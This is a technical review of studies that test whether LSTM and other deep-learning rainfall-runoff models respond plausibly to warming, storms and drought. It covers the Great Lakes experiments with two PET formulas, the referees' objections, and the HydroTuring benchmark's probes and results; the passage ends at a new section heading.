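Twelve basins are enough to reveal a problem but too few to show how widespread it is. In the conference abstract *Interrogating the Functional Realism of Deep Learning Rainfall–Runoff Models*, Bayati, Ameli and Razavi (2026) examined 672 North American catchments where an LSTM had predicted the flow well. They estimated impulse response functions, which describe how the simulated flow responds over time to a brief, isolated change in one input. The inputs were precipitation, temperature and potential evapotranspiration, the amount of water that would evaporate or pass through plants if the supply were unlimited.

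In over 70 per cent of the rain-dominated catchments, short rises in temperature went with higher simulated flow, even without rain, and with a faster river response. The network received potential evapotranspiration separately, so a change in temperature alone should perhaps have had little effect in a catchment without much snow. An increase in flow is implausible whether flow should have fallen or stayed the same.

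In snow-dominated catchments, the network often used potential evapotranspiration as a substitute for the causes of snowmelt. Both increase in spring, so the network's predictions can be accurate as long as they rise together. The predictions could be wrong in a perturbation test that changes only one, or in a future climate where their timing differs.

A network's response to a brief warm spell can differ from its response to permanent warming. Suppose that one warmer day raises the flow by 0.03 millimetres on that day and lowers it by 0.01 millimetres on each of the next five days. If the effects of separate days simply add up, making every day warmer changes the daily flow by 0.03 − 5 × 0.01 = −0.02 millimetres, so the network predicts less flow in a permanently warmer climate even though it predicts more on a single warm day. We therefore can't infer from the 70 per cent figure how many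 catchments would fail the one-degree test of Reichert and colleagues. The figure does show that implausible responses to temperature are common across catchments, even in a network with good accuracy scores.

Bayati and colleagues list several possible causes. One is that the training data mix catchments that work in different ways. In the mountains, warm weather melts snow and raises the river, and a network could wrongly apply some of that pattern to catchments without snow. This would fit Reichert and colleagues' finding that removing the higher basins improved the results. Other possible causes are seasonal patterns that make unrelated quantities rise and fall together, missing inputs, and networks' tendency to learn simple shortcuts.

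### When the expectation itself may be wrong

When a river model breaks a relation, the mistake may be in the relation rather than the model. A route program that breaks one of its relations must contain a mistake, because the relation follows from mathematics. *An innovative approach for testing bioinformatics programs using metamorphic testing* accordingly concludes that a program has bugs if it breaks a relation.

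Li, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Domain-Validity-Gated Metamorphic Testing of Scientific ML Surrogates*, argue that a failed test of a physical model is ambiguous unless the testers have recorded the conditions under which the tested relation holds. The relation may not apply to the case, the changed input may be physically unrealistic, or the permitted error may be too small for the numerical method. The testers can blame the model only after ruling out these possibilities.

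One of their examples is a network that simulates a fluid flowing around a cylinder. Flipping the whole scene upside down should flip the prediction too. A network with a median error of about 2 per cent for a single time step clearly violated this symmetry. But the symmetry depends on the shape of the scene and on the grid of points where the network calculates the flow, so they recorded the failure as a stress test result, not as a violation of an exact law.

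The expectations for rivers also depend on an assumption by Reichert and colleagues that the changes are too small to alter vegetation or soil. They mention an earlier worldwide analysis of past trends, which found that temperature and runoff both rose in parts of northern Asia without a significant trend in precipitation. Changes in snow cover and vegetation may explain this. In Europe and Canada, runoff fell despite rising precipitation, but these regions also warmed, so the result doesn't contradict the expected effect of rain alone.

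The test is least reliable for large amounts of warming, where people most need it. Experts can be fairly confident about the effect of one extra degree, because the forest and soil will stay much the same. They are less sure about four degrees, which may change what grows in the basin. A network that passes at one degree may still fail at four, and a failure there is harder to interpret.

As with the two-unit network, a response in the right direction can still have the wrong size. Suppose a basin receives 1,000 millimetres of precipitation a year, of which 600 evaporate and 400 reach the river. Ten per cent more precipitation adds 100 millimetres. A model that sends 20 of these to the river increases the flow by 5 per cent, and a model that sends 90 increases it by 22.5 per cent. Both pass a test of direction, but an engineer designing a reservoir might reach very different conclusions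 from them. Requiring a minimum change can make the test stricter. Li and colleagues did this in *HydroTuring* and found that an LSTM's response to warming had the right direction with all five random seeds but was too small with three of them.

### Comparing models and training choices

Reichert and colleagues acknowledge that the expected response is partly subjective. They therefore compare several kinds of model, and train the same network on different data and with different settings. If two versions of a network fit the record equally well but predict changes in opposite directions, at least one of them is wrong about the direction, whatever the experts expect. The comparison can also show that models that all pass the test predict changes of different sizes, as it did in the snowy basins.

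But it doesn't show which version is wrong. Reichert and colleagues considered the LSTM trained on 211 basins more plausible because its responses mostly matched their expectations, so the choice between versions still depended on expert judgement. Agreement between models is also weaker evidence than it may appear. HBV and GR4neige agreed about warming in the warm basins, but hydrologists built both on similar ideas about evaporation.

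Reichert and colleagues see more promise in hybrid models, which can build the right direction of response into their equations. They warn that a neural network placed after those equations could still change the response. If the equations guarantee that warming reduces the flow, the model passes the test no matter what data it was trained on. A modeller may want such a guarantee, but passing the test then provides no further evidence that the model is right.

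Another option is to estimate the expected response from measurements. *Assessing behavior and performance of deep learning models using dynamic fingerprints* (Kirchner, 2026) estimates how real rivers respond to rain of different intensities in wet and dry conditions, and compares this with the responses of an LSTM. The comparison covers the size and timing of the response as well as its direction. It relies less on the experts' expectations, but the measurements still come from the present climate.

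## Four degrees of warming in the Great Lakes basin

Like the one-degree test of Reichert and colleagues, Wi and Steinschneider's 2022 study of warming mainly checked the direction of the response. They trained an LSTM on 15 watersheds in California, then ran it again with every day one to four degrees warmer and precipitation unchanged. Total flow over several years fell in all 15 watersheds in three process-based models, as expected, but the LSTM predicted more flow in six. The LSTM was the most accurate of the four models in the test years, with an average NSE of 0.86, against 0.79 for the best process-based model.

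An LSTM trained on 531 basins across the United States predicted more flow in only 27 of them, all in the west. Some of these predictions may be right, because 17 of the 27 basins contain permanent snow or ice, and meltwater can feed a river for years before the ice is gone. Others were for basins in parts of southern California and Arizona with little or no snow, where Wi and Steinschneider could think of no process that would increase flow.

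They also gave the Californian LSTM an extra input, the daily evapotranspiration (water that evaporates or passes into the air through plants) calculated by a process-based model. With estimates from the Sacramento model, the network no longer predicted increased flow in any watershed. With estimates from either of the other two models, it predicted increased flow in more watersheds than before. This remedy therefore depends on choosing a good process-based model.

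Wi and Steinschneider (2024), in *On the need for physical constraints in deep learning rainfall–runoff projections*, then tested the size of the response. Nobody knows exactly how much flow a river would lose in a climate four degrees warmer, so they used a test that did not require that figure. They based it on a known flaw in some evaporation formulas.

### Two formulas for potential evapotranspiration

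Potential evapotranspiration (PET) is the evapotranspiration that would occur if water were unlimited. Modellers calculate it from weather data. The energy for evaporation comes mostly from sunlight, but temperature, humidity and wind also affect PET.

The Hamon formula uses only the temperature and the length of the day:

PET = 1.2 × 29.8 × H × e(T) / (T + 273.2)

PET is in millimetres per day, H is the number of daylight hours and T is the average temperature in °C. The saturation vapour pressure e(T), which measures how much water vapour the air can hold, is 0.611 × exp(17.27·T / (T + 237.3)) kilopascals.

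The Priestley–Taylor formula starts from the available energy:

PET = 1.1 × Δ / (Δ + γ) × R / λ

R is the net radiation, the sunlight the ground absorbs minus the heat it radiates away. Dividing R by λ, the energy needed to evaporate water, gives the depth of water that R could evaporate. Δ is the slope of e(T), which steepens as the temperature rises, and γ depends on air pressure and is about 0.066 kilopascals per degree at low altitude. With the factors 1.2 and 1.1, the two formulas give very similar long-term averages for the Great Lakes' present climate.

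Suppose a day with 12 hours of daylight warms from 10 to 14 °C. The saturation vapour pressure rises from 1.23 to 1.60 kilopascals, and PET from the Hamon formula rises 28 per cent, from 1.86 to 2.39 millimetres. In the Priestley–Taylor formula, the fraction Δ / (Δ + γ) rises from 0.555 to 0.611, so PET rises by only 10 per cent if the net radiation stays the same.

The Hamon formula works well enough in the present climate because warm weather and strong sunlight usually occur together in summer, and it attributes their combined effect to temperature. Climate change raises temperature much more consistently than sunlight, so the formula overstates the increase in potential evapotranspiration (PET). Several earlier studies found that formulas of this kind lead river models to predict unrealistically large losses of flow.

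Wi and Steinschneider used this flaw to test the models, training each one once with each version of PET. The two versions are almost interchangeable in the historical record, but after four degrees of warming the Hamon version was about 16 per cent higher on average. If a model has learned how evaporation depends on PET, it should predict less water loss with the Priestley–Taylor version. If it has learned to estimate evaporation from temperature instead, it should predict about the same loss with both, because the temperatures are identical.

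### Six models for 212 watersheds

The study covers 212 watersheds of at least 200 square kilometres each that drain into the Great Lakes and the Ottawa River. Wi and Steinschneider trained the models on 141 of them, using data from 2000 to 2010, and kept the other 71 watersheds and the years 2011 to 2017 for testing. They calibrated three process-based models, HBV, HYMOD and the Sacramento model, to one watershed at a time, and trained three networks on all 141 watersheds together.

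One network was an ordinary LSTM that took as inputs nine daily weather variables, including PET, and 30 fixed characteristics of each watershed, such as slope, soil and average temperature. Nothing in its design prevents it from predicting more water in the river than has fallen as rain and snow.

The mass-conserving LSTM (MC-LSTM) tracks all the water that enters it. Precipitation enters its memory cells, which store it, exchange it or release it. The predicted flow is the water that the cells release, excluding the water from one "trash cell", which represents evaporation and any other losses. The network can't create water, but it can discard any amount of the water it receives.

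The last network, MC-LSTM-PET, limits what the trash cell can discard. If L is the water that this cell releases on a given day, the predicted flow is

flow = water released by the other cells + ReLU(L − PET)

If L is 5 millimetres and PET is 3, the extra 2 millimetres go back into the river. If L is below PET, the ReLU returns zero and nothing changes.

All three networks were accurate in the 71 watersheds held back from training, each with a median KGE above 0.71 in both periods. The process-based models, using parameters taken from a nearby training watershed, reached only 0.54 to 0.58. Someone choosing a model by its accuracy in new places would have chosen a network, but would have had little reason to prefer one of the three over the others.

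### Losses of 6 to 25 per cent

For the warming test, Wi and Steinschneider added 4 °C to every day's minimum and maximum temperature and recalculated PET. They left precipitation, sunlight, humidity, wind and air pressure at their historical values. They ran the test on the watersheds and years used for training, so that differences between the predictions would reflect the models' design rather than how well they generalize to new places.

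With the Hamon formula, the models broadly agreed: both the networks and the process-based models predicted a median loss of average flow between 17 and 25 per cent. With the Priestley–Taylor formula, the median loss fell to between 6 and 9 per cent in the process-based models, but the LSTM still predicted a loss of 20 per cent. The LSTM would have passed a test that checked only whether it predicted a decrease in flow.

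The MC-LSTM also responded little to the choice of formula, so conserving mass was not enough to make a model sensitive to it. Only MC-LSTM-PET predicted considerably smaller water losses with the Priestley–Taylor formula, and its predicted losses were close to those of the process-based models with both formulas.

The LSTM might have failed because it was trained only on the climate of the Great Lakes, between about 40 and 50 degrees north. To check this, Wi and Steinschneider repeated the test with the national LSTM from their 2022 study, whose training basins extend south to about 26 degrees. Its inputs include temperature, sunlight and vapour pressure, but not PET. Its median loss of flow in 29 watersheds within the Great Lakes basin was even larger, at about 25 per cent. Training on warmer basins had made increases in flow rare in the earlier study, but it did not prevent excessive losses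 in this one.

### Temperature as a substitute for sunlight

To find out why the national LSTM predicted large flow losses, Wi and Steinschneider compared pairs of its training basins whose long-term precipitation differed by no more than 1 per cent. When one basin was 4 °C warmer than the other, it had on average about 20 per cent less flow, 20 per cent more PET and 9 per cent more sunlight. Warming a single basin by 4 °C without extra sunlight raises its PET by only 9 to 14 per cent, with a median of 11.5. The network's predicted loss is therefore close to the difference in flow between a cooler basin and a warmer, sunnier one.

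A simplified example shows why the training data may not correct this mistake. Suppose every basin that is 4 °C warmer also has 9 per cent more sunlight, and the temperature adds 11.5 per cent to PET and the sunlight 8.5 per cent. A network that links the whole 20 per cent to temperature fits these basins as well as one that divides it correctly. Their predictions differ only if the temperature rises alone, when the first network predicts an increase of 20 per cent and the second 11.5 per cent.

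Real temperature and sunlight are less tightly linked. The median within-basin correlation between their daily values is 0.85, so a linear relation with one explains about 72 per cent of the variation in the other. The remaining variation could in principle help a network separate their effects, but a network that separates them wrongly may lose very little accuracy. Wi and Steinschneider suggest the correlation only as a possible cause, and they did not retrain the network on data with a weaker correlation.

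The Great Lakes LSTM received PET directly, so it didn't have to learn the effect of sunlight. But PET's average correlation with temperature is 0.83 for the Priestley–Taylor version and 0.94 for the Hamon version, so the network could rely largely on temperature instead. In Xu and colleagues' three-body experiment, adding a physically suitable input greatly improved extrapolation. The Great Lakes LSTM also had a suitable input but apparently made little use of it.

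### What a limit on water loss can and cannot do

Some evidence suggests that the PET limit made the network's internal water balance more realistic. Wi and Steinschneider compared the water in the trash cell with satellite-based estimates of evapotranspiration, which they had not used in training. MC-LSTM-PET matched these estimates about as well as the best process-based models, whose median KGE was 0.79 to 0.80. The MC-LSTM scored only 0.53 to 0.57, and on many days it discarded two to five times the estimated evapotranspiration. The comparison is not fully independent, because the satellite-based estimates start from Priestley–Taylor PET.

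Agreement with the process-based models about warming is weaker evidence, because they also use PET to determine evaporation. But the result shows that a network can include this link without losing much accuracy. MC-LSTM-PET had the smallest overall bias of the six models in the watersheds not used for training.

Larisa Tarasova, one of the paper's three referees, called the limit crude because water can also leave a watershed through deep groundwater. She asked Wi and Steinschneider why they had not used a hybrid model, which combines a network with a fuller set of equations. The journal published her comments with the preprint, *On the need for physical constraints in deep learning rainfall-runoff projections* (Wi and Steinschneider, 2023).

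In *Response to Reviewers*, Wi and Steinschneider accepted that the limit may be too strict where people pump water out or where much of it seeps into deep aquifers, but considered it reasonable for fairly large, gently sloping watersheds in a humid climate. They added that hybrid models contain even more assumptions and had done worse than an LSTM in cold regions, very dry regions and basins with heavy human use. They regard MC-LSTM-PET as already a simple hybrid, but do not claim that it is the best one.

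The limit also works in only one direction. It prevents the network from losing more water than PET, but not from losing too little.

### Warming the basin descriptions

This weakness appeared when Wi and Steinschneider changed the fixed descriptions as well as the daily weather. Four of the descriptions depend on temperature: average temperature, average PET, the ratio of PET to precipitation, and the share of precipitation that falls on days below freezing. All four would change in a climate four degrees warmer, so updating them seems more consistent than leaving them alone.

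The predictions got worse. All three Great Lakes networks, including MC-LSTM-PET, now predicted more flow in 15 to 40 per cent of the watersheds, depending on the network and the PET formula, although only the temperature and PET had changed. This happened most often with the ordinary LSTM. The average temperatures of the training watersheds cover a limited range, so adding four degrees could produce a description unlike any in the training data. The national LSTM, trained on a much wider range of basins, gave similar predictions whether or not its descriptions changed.

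The way a network uses the descriptions may also make them unsuitable for such experiments. In *Are Deep Learning Models in Hydrology Entity Aware?*, Heudorfer, Gupta and Loritz (2025) trained LSTMs on 531 American catchments with and without the descriptions. Including them greatly improved predictions for catchments in the training data but only slightly for new ones. Heudorfer and colleagues suspect that the network uses the descriptions largely as labels to identify each catchment. If so, changing a description would give the network little information about how the catchment had changed.

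They tested this by simulating deforestation. In the descriptions of 63 catchments, they halved the forest cover and reduced the measures of leaf area and greenness. Field studies show that rivers carry more water after such forest loss, because fewer trees take up water. The predicted flow rose by 6.9 per cent overall but fell in 43 per cent of the catchments.

Updating the descriptions doesn't always push the predictions in the same direction. In *HydroTuring*, Li and colleagues found that updating them strengthened an LSTM's response to warming. A modeller simulating a warmer climate therefore has to decide how to handle these inputs, and the decision can even reverse the sign of the predicted change in flow.

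### The process-based models as a yardstick

The claim that the LSTM loses too much water depends on the process-based models being roughly right. Tarasova questioned this because those models sometimes differed more from each other than from the networks. They disagreed on the direction of change in low flows, defined as the lowest 30 per cent. With the Priestley–Taylor formula, HBV and HYMOD mostly predicted increases, while the Sacramento model predicted a decrease.

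In response, Wi and Steinschneider recalibrated each process-based model ten times from different starting points. They also switched to the error measure they had used to train the networks. The new calibrations didn't explain the disagreement about low flows, but the conclusions stayed the same for average flow, for which the three models' median losses were all between 6 and 9 per cent.

Process-based models can also be less reliable in a changed climate. Santos, Andréassian and colleagues (2025) tested three of them in 352 catchments in Denmark, France and Sweden in *Lack of robustness of hydrological models*. They checked whether the models' errors depended on how the climate differed from that of the calibration period, and found possible problems in a significant number of catchments for each model.

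A rough calculation can check these losses without relying on any of the models. Suppose a watershed receives 900 millimetres of precipitation a year, of which 500 evaporate and 400 reach the river. If PET rises by 11.5 per cent, evaporation should rise by at most the same percentage, because drier soil limits it. That is at most 58 millimetres, or about 14 per cent of the flow. A loss of 20 per cent would require 80 millimetres of extra evaporation. This supports the view that losses of 20 or 25 per cent are too large for a typical watershed of this kind. It doesn't prove that the LSTM is wrong everywhere, because the percentage loss can be larger in watersheds where more of the precipitation evaporates.

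### Snowmelt

Another referee, Shijie Jiang, objected that the study concentrated on PET and neglected snow. Process-based models contain equations for snow, but a network has to learn its effects from the data. Jiang suggested that this could explain some of the differences between the two kinds of model, especially in the timing of the flow.

The models did differ on timing, which Wi and Steinschneider measured by the day on which half of the year's flow has passed. In the process-based models, warming made this day zero to 60 days earlier, depending on the watershed. The range for the Great Lakes networks was much narrower, and their median shift was about a week smaller. The national LSTM's shifts were closer to those of the process-based models, perhaps because it was trained on a greater variety of snowy and snow-free basins.

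Wi and Steinschneider agreed that they should have connected the timing with snow, and they added monthly flows to the paper's supplement. But they defended their focus on PET. Earlier melting moves water from one season to another, whereas the average flow over many years depends mainly on how much water enters the watershed and how much leaves it before reaching the river. If precipitation doesn't change, only those losses can change the average much.

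This answer is persuasive for the main result, although the two effects are not completely separate, because more runoff in winter may leave less water to evaporate in summer. In their 2022 study, Wi and Steinschneider considered whether this could increase a river's annual flow under warming. They thought it unlikely because several studies of American rivers had linked warming to a smaller share of precipitation reaching the river.

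### Warming without the rest of the weather

The third referee, Daniel Klotz, a co-author of the 2018 study that tested LSTMs on 241 catchments, raised the most fundamental objection. He recommended publication and called the work important, but he pointed out that no catchment has ever had, or will ever have, exactly four degrees added to every day while sunlight, wind and precipitation stay the same. The warming test therefore used a physically implausible input to judge whether a response was physically plausible.

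Klotz wrote that his own group had avoided such experiments because they knew that networks cannot cope with arbitrary changes in how their inputs vary together. Statistical learning assumes that new data resemble the training data. On this view, anyone familiar with machine learning should expect a network to fail the warming test, and the surprising result is that MC-LSTM-PET did well with so few built-in assumptions.

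Adding the same number to every temperature doesn't change the correlation between temperature and sunlight, but it does change which values occur together. A mild March day with weak sunlight now has a temperature that used to occur on a sunnier day in April.

Jiang made the related point that a test changing only temperature and PET leaves out other parts of "climate change". Warmer air can hold more water vapour, about 30 per cent more at 14 °C than at 10 °C according to the formula for e(T), which tends to make heavy rain heavier. More carbon dioxide also affects vegetation and therefore runoff.

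Wi and Steinschneider accepted much of this criticism. They added a subtitle that describes the study as a sensitivity analysis and replaced many references to climate change and projections. In the largely rewritten discussion, they describe the added warmth as a covariate shift and say that some loss of accuracy is to be expected. They also changed the preprint's conclusion that physical considerations "are necessary" for realistic projections to "may be necessary" in the final version.

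Their reply about correlated inputs is less convincing. For the national LSTM, they had adjusted vapour pressure along with temperature because the two are closely linked. Jiang asked why they had not done the same for other inputs, and they answered that almost all the other correlations were weak. This is hard to reconcile with the 0.85 correlation between temperature and sunlight they report in the paper.

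Klotz's objection is weakest, however, for sunlight. Greenhouse warming will raise temperatures without a matching increase in sunlight, and Wi and Steinschneider cite climate model projections that support keeping sunlight at its historical level in this region. A network that treats temperature as a substitute for sunlight is therefore likely to overestimate losses in a real warmer climate too. The objection is stronger for humidity and precipitation, which the Great Lakes test held fixed but which would change with temperature.

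The comparison between the two PET formulas is also still valid, because all the Great Lakes models received the same unrealistic weather. MC-LSTM-PET's results differed between the formulas, while the ordinary LSTM's hardly did. The test can't estimate the LSTM's error in an actual projection. Losses of 20 per cent in this experiment do not mean that the network would predict losses of 20 per cent if humidity, rain and everything else changed too.

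For a more realistic test, Wi and Steinschneider recommend using weather from climate models, in which all the variables change together. But modellers usually correct climate model output statistically before using it in a river model, and correcting temperature, rain and sunlight separately can again break the links between them.

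## A benchmark of physical tests for water models

Reichert and colleagues, and Wi and Steinschneider, each designed a test for a handful of models. In November 2026, Li and colleagues released the first version of HydroTuring, a shared set of 37 tests, called probes, that anyone can run on a water model. Each probe checks one physical requirement, such as that no water disappears or that warmer air reduces runoff, and returns a pass or a fail.

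### A model that loses 15 per cent of its water

Li and colleagues use a synthetic experiment to show why accuracy scores are not enough. They fitted two simple models to the same daily flow record. One model conserves water exactly and has an NSE of 0.97. The other sends 15 per cent of its water to a sink that appears nowhere in its outputs, yet its NSE is 0.93. A widely cited guideline would rate both models as very good, because it applies that rating to any NSE above 0.75.

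A rough calculation suggests how this can happen. In the catchment used earlier, 600 of the year's 1,000 millimetres of precipitation evaporate and 400 reach the river. The leaky model loses 150 millimetres. If the whole loss came out of the river's share, the flow would be 250 millimetres, or 37.5 per cent too low. Predictions that are too low by that percentage every day score only 0.42 on the five-day flow record used earlier to explain NSE, so the loss would be obvious. But calibration can adjust the model so that only 450 millimetres evaporate and the river again receives 400. The error can then be found only by checking the evaporation.

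Bouaziz, Fenicia and colleagues (2021), in *Behind the scenes of streamflow model performance*, note that streamflow is often the only variable used to evaluate hydrological models. The leak and the missing evaporation cancel out in the recorded climate, but may not in a different one.

HydroTuring detects the leak by checking the water budget:

P + G − E − Q − A = ΔS

P is precipitation, G is water exchanged with the surroundings (for example, groundwater from a neighbouring catchment), E is evapotranspiration, Q is runoff and A is water that people withdraw. ΔS is the change in the water stored in snow, soil, plant canopy, groundwater and channels. If the leaky model's stores end the year as full as they began, the left side is 1,000 − 450 − 400 = 150 millimetres and the right side is zero. The gap is 15 per cent of precipitation, which exceeds HydroTuring's limit of 5 per cent.

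### How the probes work

Of the 37 probes, 24 test the conservation of mass, seven the conservation of energy and six the conservation of momentum. One energy probe dries out a surface under constant radiation and checks that the energy no longer used for evaporation heats the air and the ground. One momentum probe checks that the depth and flow in a steady channel balance gravity against friction. The momentum probes check only conditions of this kind, and none yet tests the full equations for changing flow.

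Eighteen probes compare two or more runs of the same case, usually with one input changed, as in metamorphic testing. These comparisons are needed because a model that ignores temperature can still balance its budget in any single run.

The software generates the weather from a recorded random seed when the test starts, so a model has no fixed set of cases to memorise. Most probes use three or five seeds, and a model must pass with every seed. The model runs in a sealed container without network access and receives the weather and a description of the catchment, but not the pass criteria or their tolerances.

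The probes themselves are public, however, so a developer can still tune a model to satisfy them. Li and colleagues therefore let evaluators add private probes. They describe the public set as a smoke test (a quick check for serious faults before a model goes into use), not a certificate.

### Testing the tests

A faulty test can fail a sound model or pass a broken one. To guard against this, Li and colleagues built or adapted 77 reference models, of which 18 obey the relevant law exactly and 59 each contain one deliberate defect. They accept a test only if its exact models pass and its defective models fail on the intended criterion.

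The leaky model is one of the 59. Another sets its storage to whatever value balances the budget, so it always satisfies the closure criterion, but its storage leaves the physically possible range, which a separate criterion detects. A third smooths its runoff over seven days centred on the current one, so its output depends on rain that hasn't fallen yet. A fourth is especially relevant to extrapolation because it loses water only in weather outside the range it was built for. A probe with very large storms detects the loss.

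The reference models also help to set the tolerances. For the water budget, the exact models have practically zero error and the leaky model has an error of 15 per cent. The largest error among the 22 evaluated models with a reported figure is 2.5 per cent. Any limit between 2.6 and 15 per cent would therefore give the same results as the chosen limit of 5 per cent.

Other limits matter more, such as the one in a probe that makes the largest storm in the record up to ten times larger and requires at least 10 per cent of the added rain to run off. In a defective model that caps daily runoff at 25 millimetres, between 1 and 22 per cent ran off, depending on the seed, and the model passed with four seeds out of ten. Testing with three seeds makes missing the defect much less likely, because the capped model passes with all three in only 4 of the 120 possible sets. In the exact model, a single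 bucket of water, 56 to 100 per cent ran off, so a limit of 30 per cent would have separated the two models with every seed, although other sound models might have failed it.

This validation shows that the probes detect defects their designers thought of, but they may miss others. Most of the mass probes use the same four exact models, which are also conventional process-based models. Where a probe sets a minimum size for a response, that minimum may reflect how such models behave as well as what the conservation law requires.

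### Results for 32 models

Li and colleagues evaluated three of the exact models, 22 other process-based models and seven AI-based ones. The exact models passed every probe that applied to them, as expected, since they had helped to validate the probes. The other process-based models passed 76 per cent of their scored tests and the AI-based models 74 per cent.

These similar shares are weak evidence about neural networks in general. Five of the seven AI-based entries are one network, a mass-conserving perceptron, saved at different stages of training. Like the MC-LSTM, it conserves water by design. A sixth, dHBV2, is a hybrid model built around the equations of HBV, and only the seventh is an ordinary LSTM.

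| Models | Tests passed | Tests scored | Share passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mass-conserving perceptron, five versions | 78 | 101 | 77% |
| dHBV2 | 15 | 21 | 71% |
| Flood-forecasting LSTM | 5 | 11 | 45% |
| 22 process-based models | 302 | 398 | 76% |

The LSTM's pass rate isn't directly comparable with the others because fewer tests applied to it. The process-based models also vary widely. mHM passed 21 of 22 tests, while Raven passed 7.

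No evaluated model exceeded the 5 per cent limit on the water budget over a whole record, but there were other failures. In a model called HYPE, the soil held 363 millimetres of water although its capacity was 320. Another model, XAJ, failed to balance the budget in 133 of 1,316 individual rain events. The hardest test withdrew 380 millimetres of water for irrigation over ten years. Of the 27 models with a score, 22 failed it, and 20 of these didn't respond to the withdrawal at all. Those 20 probably can't represent irrigation, which matters for some uses but is a different kind of fault from mishandling rain.

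The perceptron's water-budget error was below 0.001 per cent in all five versions, yet each version failed between two and six other probes. In four versions, a storm on wet soil didn't produce enough extra runoff over the same storm on dry soil. Longer training didn't reliably help. The version saved after 27 passes through the training data failed two probes, while the one saved after 2,707 passes failed six. Conserving water wasn't enough for the MC-LSTM in the Great Lakes study either.

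*On strictly enforced mass conservation constraints for modeling the rainfall-runoff process* found that forcing a model to conserve water appears to reduce its overall skill. One proposed reason is errors in the rain and flow data. If 1,000 millimetres of rain fall but the gauges record only 900, a model that balances the recorded budget has 100 millimetres too little to distribute. A network without this constraint can learn to compensate for the missing water, so it might fail a closure probe and still predict river flow more accurately.

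### Outputs that models do not report

The 32 models and 37 probes form 1,184 pairs, and 579 of them, or 49 per cent, have no score. In 499 cases the model doesn't report a variable that the probe needs. In the other 80, the model and the probe are incompatible, for instance because they use different time steps. The unscored share is 30 per cent for mass, 84 per cent for energy and 82 per cent for momentum, so the results mostly concern water budgets and the response of runoff. Two of the probes that link water and energy have scores for only three evaluated models, and all three failed. These results are provisional because the radiation supplied by the probes may not match the radiation that the models' interface software calculates.

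A missing score counts neither for nor against a model, so a model passes HydroTuring as a whole if it passes every probe that applies to it, even if only one applies, as with a model called CFE. A model that reports fewer variables has fewer ways to fail. If the leaky model reported only river flow, the closure probes wouldn't apply to it, and its loss of 15 per cent would again go unnoticed. Li and colleagues therefore always give the number of scored probes along with the share passed, and they recommend that models report more of their internal stores and flows.

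### Six failures of a flood-forecasting LSTM

The LSTM belongs to the family of networks that Google uses to forecast floods. *The next chapter in flood resilience* (Nearing and Cohen, 2026) announced the release of code for two versions, one from a 2024 study and a newer one that now runs on Google's public Flood Hub. *Extending Medium-Range Global Flood Forecasts* (Cohen, Amira and colleagues, 2026) reports a median NSE of 0.83 for the newer version's same-day predictions on rivers in its training data, but in years outside that data. Li and colleagues tested publicly released weights from the line of models behind the 2024 study.

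The LSTM reports only flow, so 26 of the 37 probes didn't apply. It passed five of the other eleven. Its flow didn't respond to a storm before the storm arrived, settled down under constant weather, stayed within broad limits set by the rain and evaporation, increased when the soil was wetter, and didn't depend on the catchment's area when expressed as a depth of water. It failed these six:

| Change | Requirement | LSTM's result |
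|---|---|---|
| Air 3 °C warmer or cooler, same rain | Runoff changes by at least 0.10 mm for each mm of change in PET | 0.088 mm |
| Largest storm made up to ten times larger | At least 10% of the added rain runs off | 7% |
| 120 mm of rain added on one day | Runoff is never lower afterwards | 0.18 mm a day lower |
| Snow falls as rain instead | Runoff changes by at most 5% of the rain | 8.4% lower |
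| Two years without rain | Runoff only declines | Nearly constant at 0.3 mm a day |
| Same weather in hourly and daily steps | Runoff differs by at most 10% of precipitation | 73.8% |

The LSTM narrowly failed the warming probe, which requires runoff to fall by at least 10 millimetres for every 100 millimetres that warming adds to PET (a limit of 0.10). In the run shown in the table, runoff fell by 8.8 millimetres in the LSTM and by 20 in the exact bucket. The LSTM would have passed in this run if the limit had been 0.08, and it met the 0.10 limit with two of the five seeds.

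The limit is a judgement about how this particular catchment should respond, because conservation of water doesn't determine it. Much of the extra PET can become actual evaporation in a wet catchment, but little can in a dry one, where the soil has hardly any water left to lose. The limit also sets only a minimum loss of flow, so a network that predicts far too large a loss under warming, as the Great Lakes LSTM did, could pass.

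The LSTM's failure on the enlarged storm depends much less on the limit. The model turned only 35 of the 526 millimetres of added rain into runoff, about 7 per cent, when the test required 10. The test catchment's soil can hold at most 320 millimetres, so even if it were completely dry, more than 200 millimetres would be left over, and almost all of that would have to reach the river. This excess is about 39 per cent of the added rain.

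The rule that added rain must never lower the flow ignores an exception that Reichert and colleagues allowed for, which is that a larger flood may recede slightly earlier. This effect is probably small in the test catchment, which covers only 250 square kilometres, but a model that reproduces it could fail a strict version of the rule. The snow probe has a similar weakness because rain reaches the soil sooner than meltwater would. A different amount may therefore evaporate before reaching the river, so conserving water doesn't strictly require equal runoff.

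The constant flow during the drought may come from the network's limited input. According to Cohen and colleagues, both versions of Google's model use 365 days of past weather for a prediction. In the second rainless year, all of those days are dry, so the rainfall input is the same on day 400 of the drought as on day 700, even though real groundwater would keep draining between them.

The largest discrepancy, between hourly and daily data, is the least relevant to normal use. Google trained the LSTM on daily data, so it treats each hourly value as a full day's. By Li and colleagues' rules, this probe doesn't apply to models that don't support time steps shorter than a day, but they scored the LSTM because it accepts any sequence without information about the time step. The result is useful because it shows that the software has no safeguard against the wrong kind of data, but it isn't evidence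 that the network breaks a physical law in its intended use.

### An average catchment and artificial weather

Most probes use one invented catchment, with weather that doesn't match the climate of any gauged basin. This makes the experiments easy to control, but it tests a network trained on real rivers under unfamiliar conditions. The test data lack some of the LSTM's usual inputs, such as air pressure and radiation, so Li and colleagues estimated them from the artificial weather. They calculated some of the catchment attributes from the first year of that weather and set the rest to their averages in the training data.

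The newer Google model uses 92 such descriptions, including glacier cover, population and gross domestic product. Setting many of them to their averages could describe a place with small areas of glacier, city and desert. Each value is ordinary, but perhaps no real catchment has that combination.

Li and colleagues acknowledge that they can't always tell whether a network has failed because it violates physics or because the inputs lie far outside its training distribution. Klotz objected on similar grounds to adding four degrees to every day's temperature in the Great Lakes. Someone who wants to know how a network extrapolates may care about either kind of failure. But a failure in this invented catchment doesn't show that the same network would fail on a real river in a warmer climate, where the inputs might be much less unusual.

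The choice of substitute values can also change the verdict. In an early test of dHBV2, the probe didn't supply an input describing how seasonal the climate was. One reasonable substitute reduced the runoff's coefficient of variation (its standard deviation divided by its mean) from 1.1 to 0.07, which changed two verdicts. A HydroTuring result therefore applies to a model together with the software that prepares its inputs.

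Li and colleagues plan a version that uses real catchments. A proposal names four in the United States: one with alpine snow, one with a rainy maritime climate, one on porous limestone and one in farmed lowlands. The weather would still be artificial, so a failure could have either cause.

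## Extreme storms fed to a flood model

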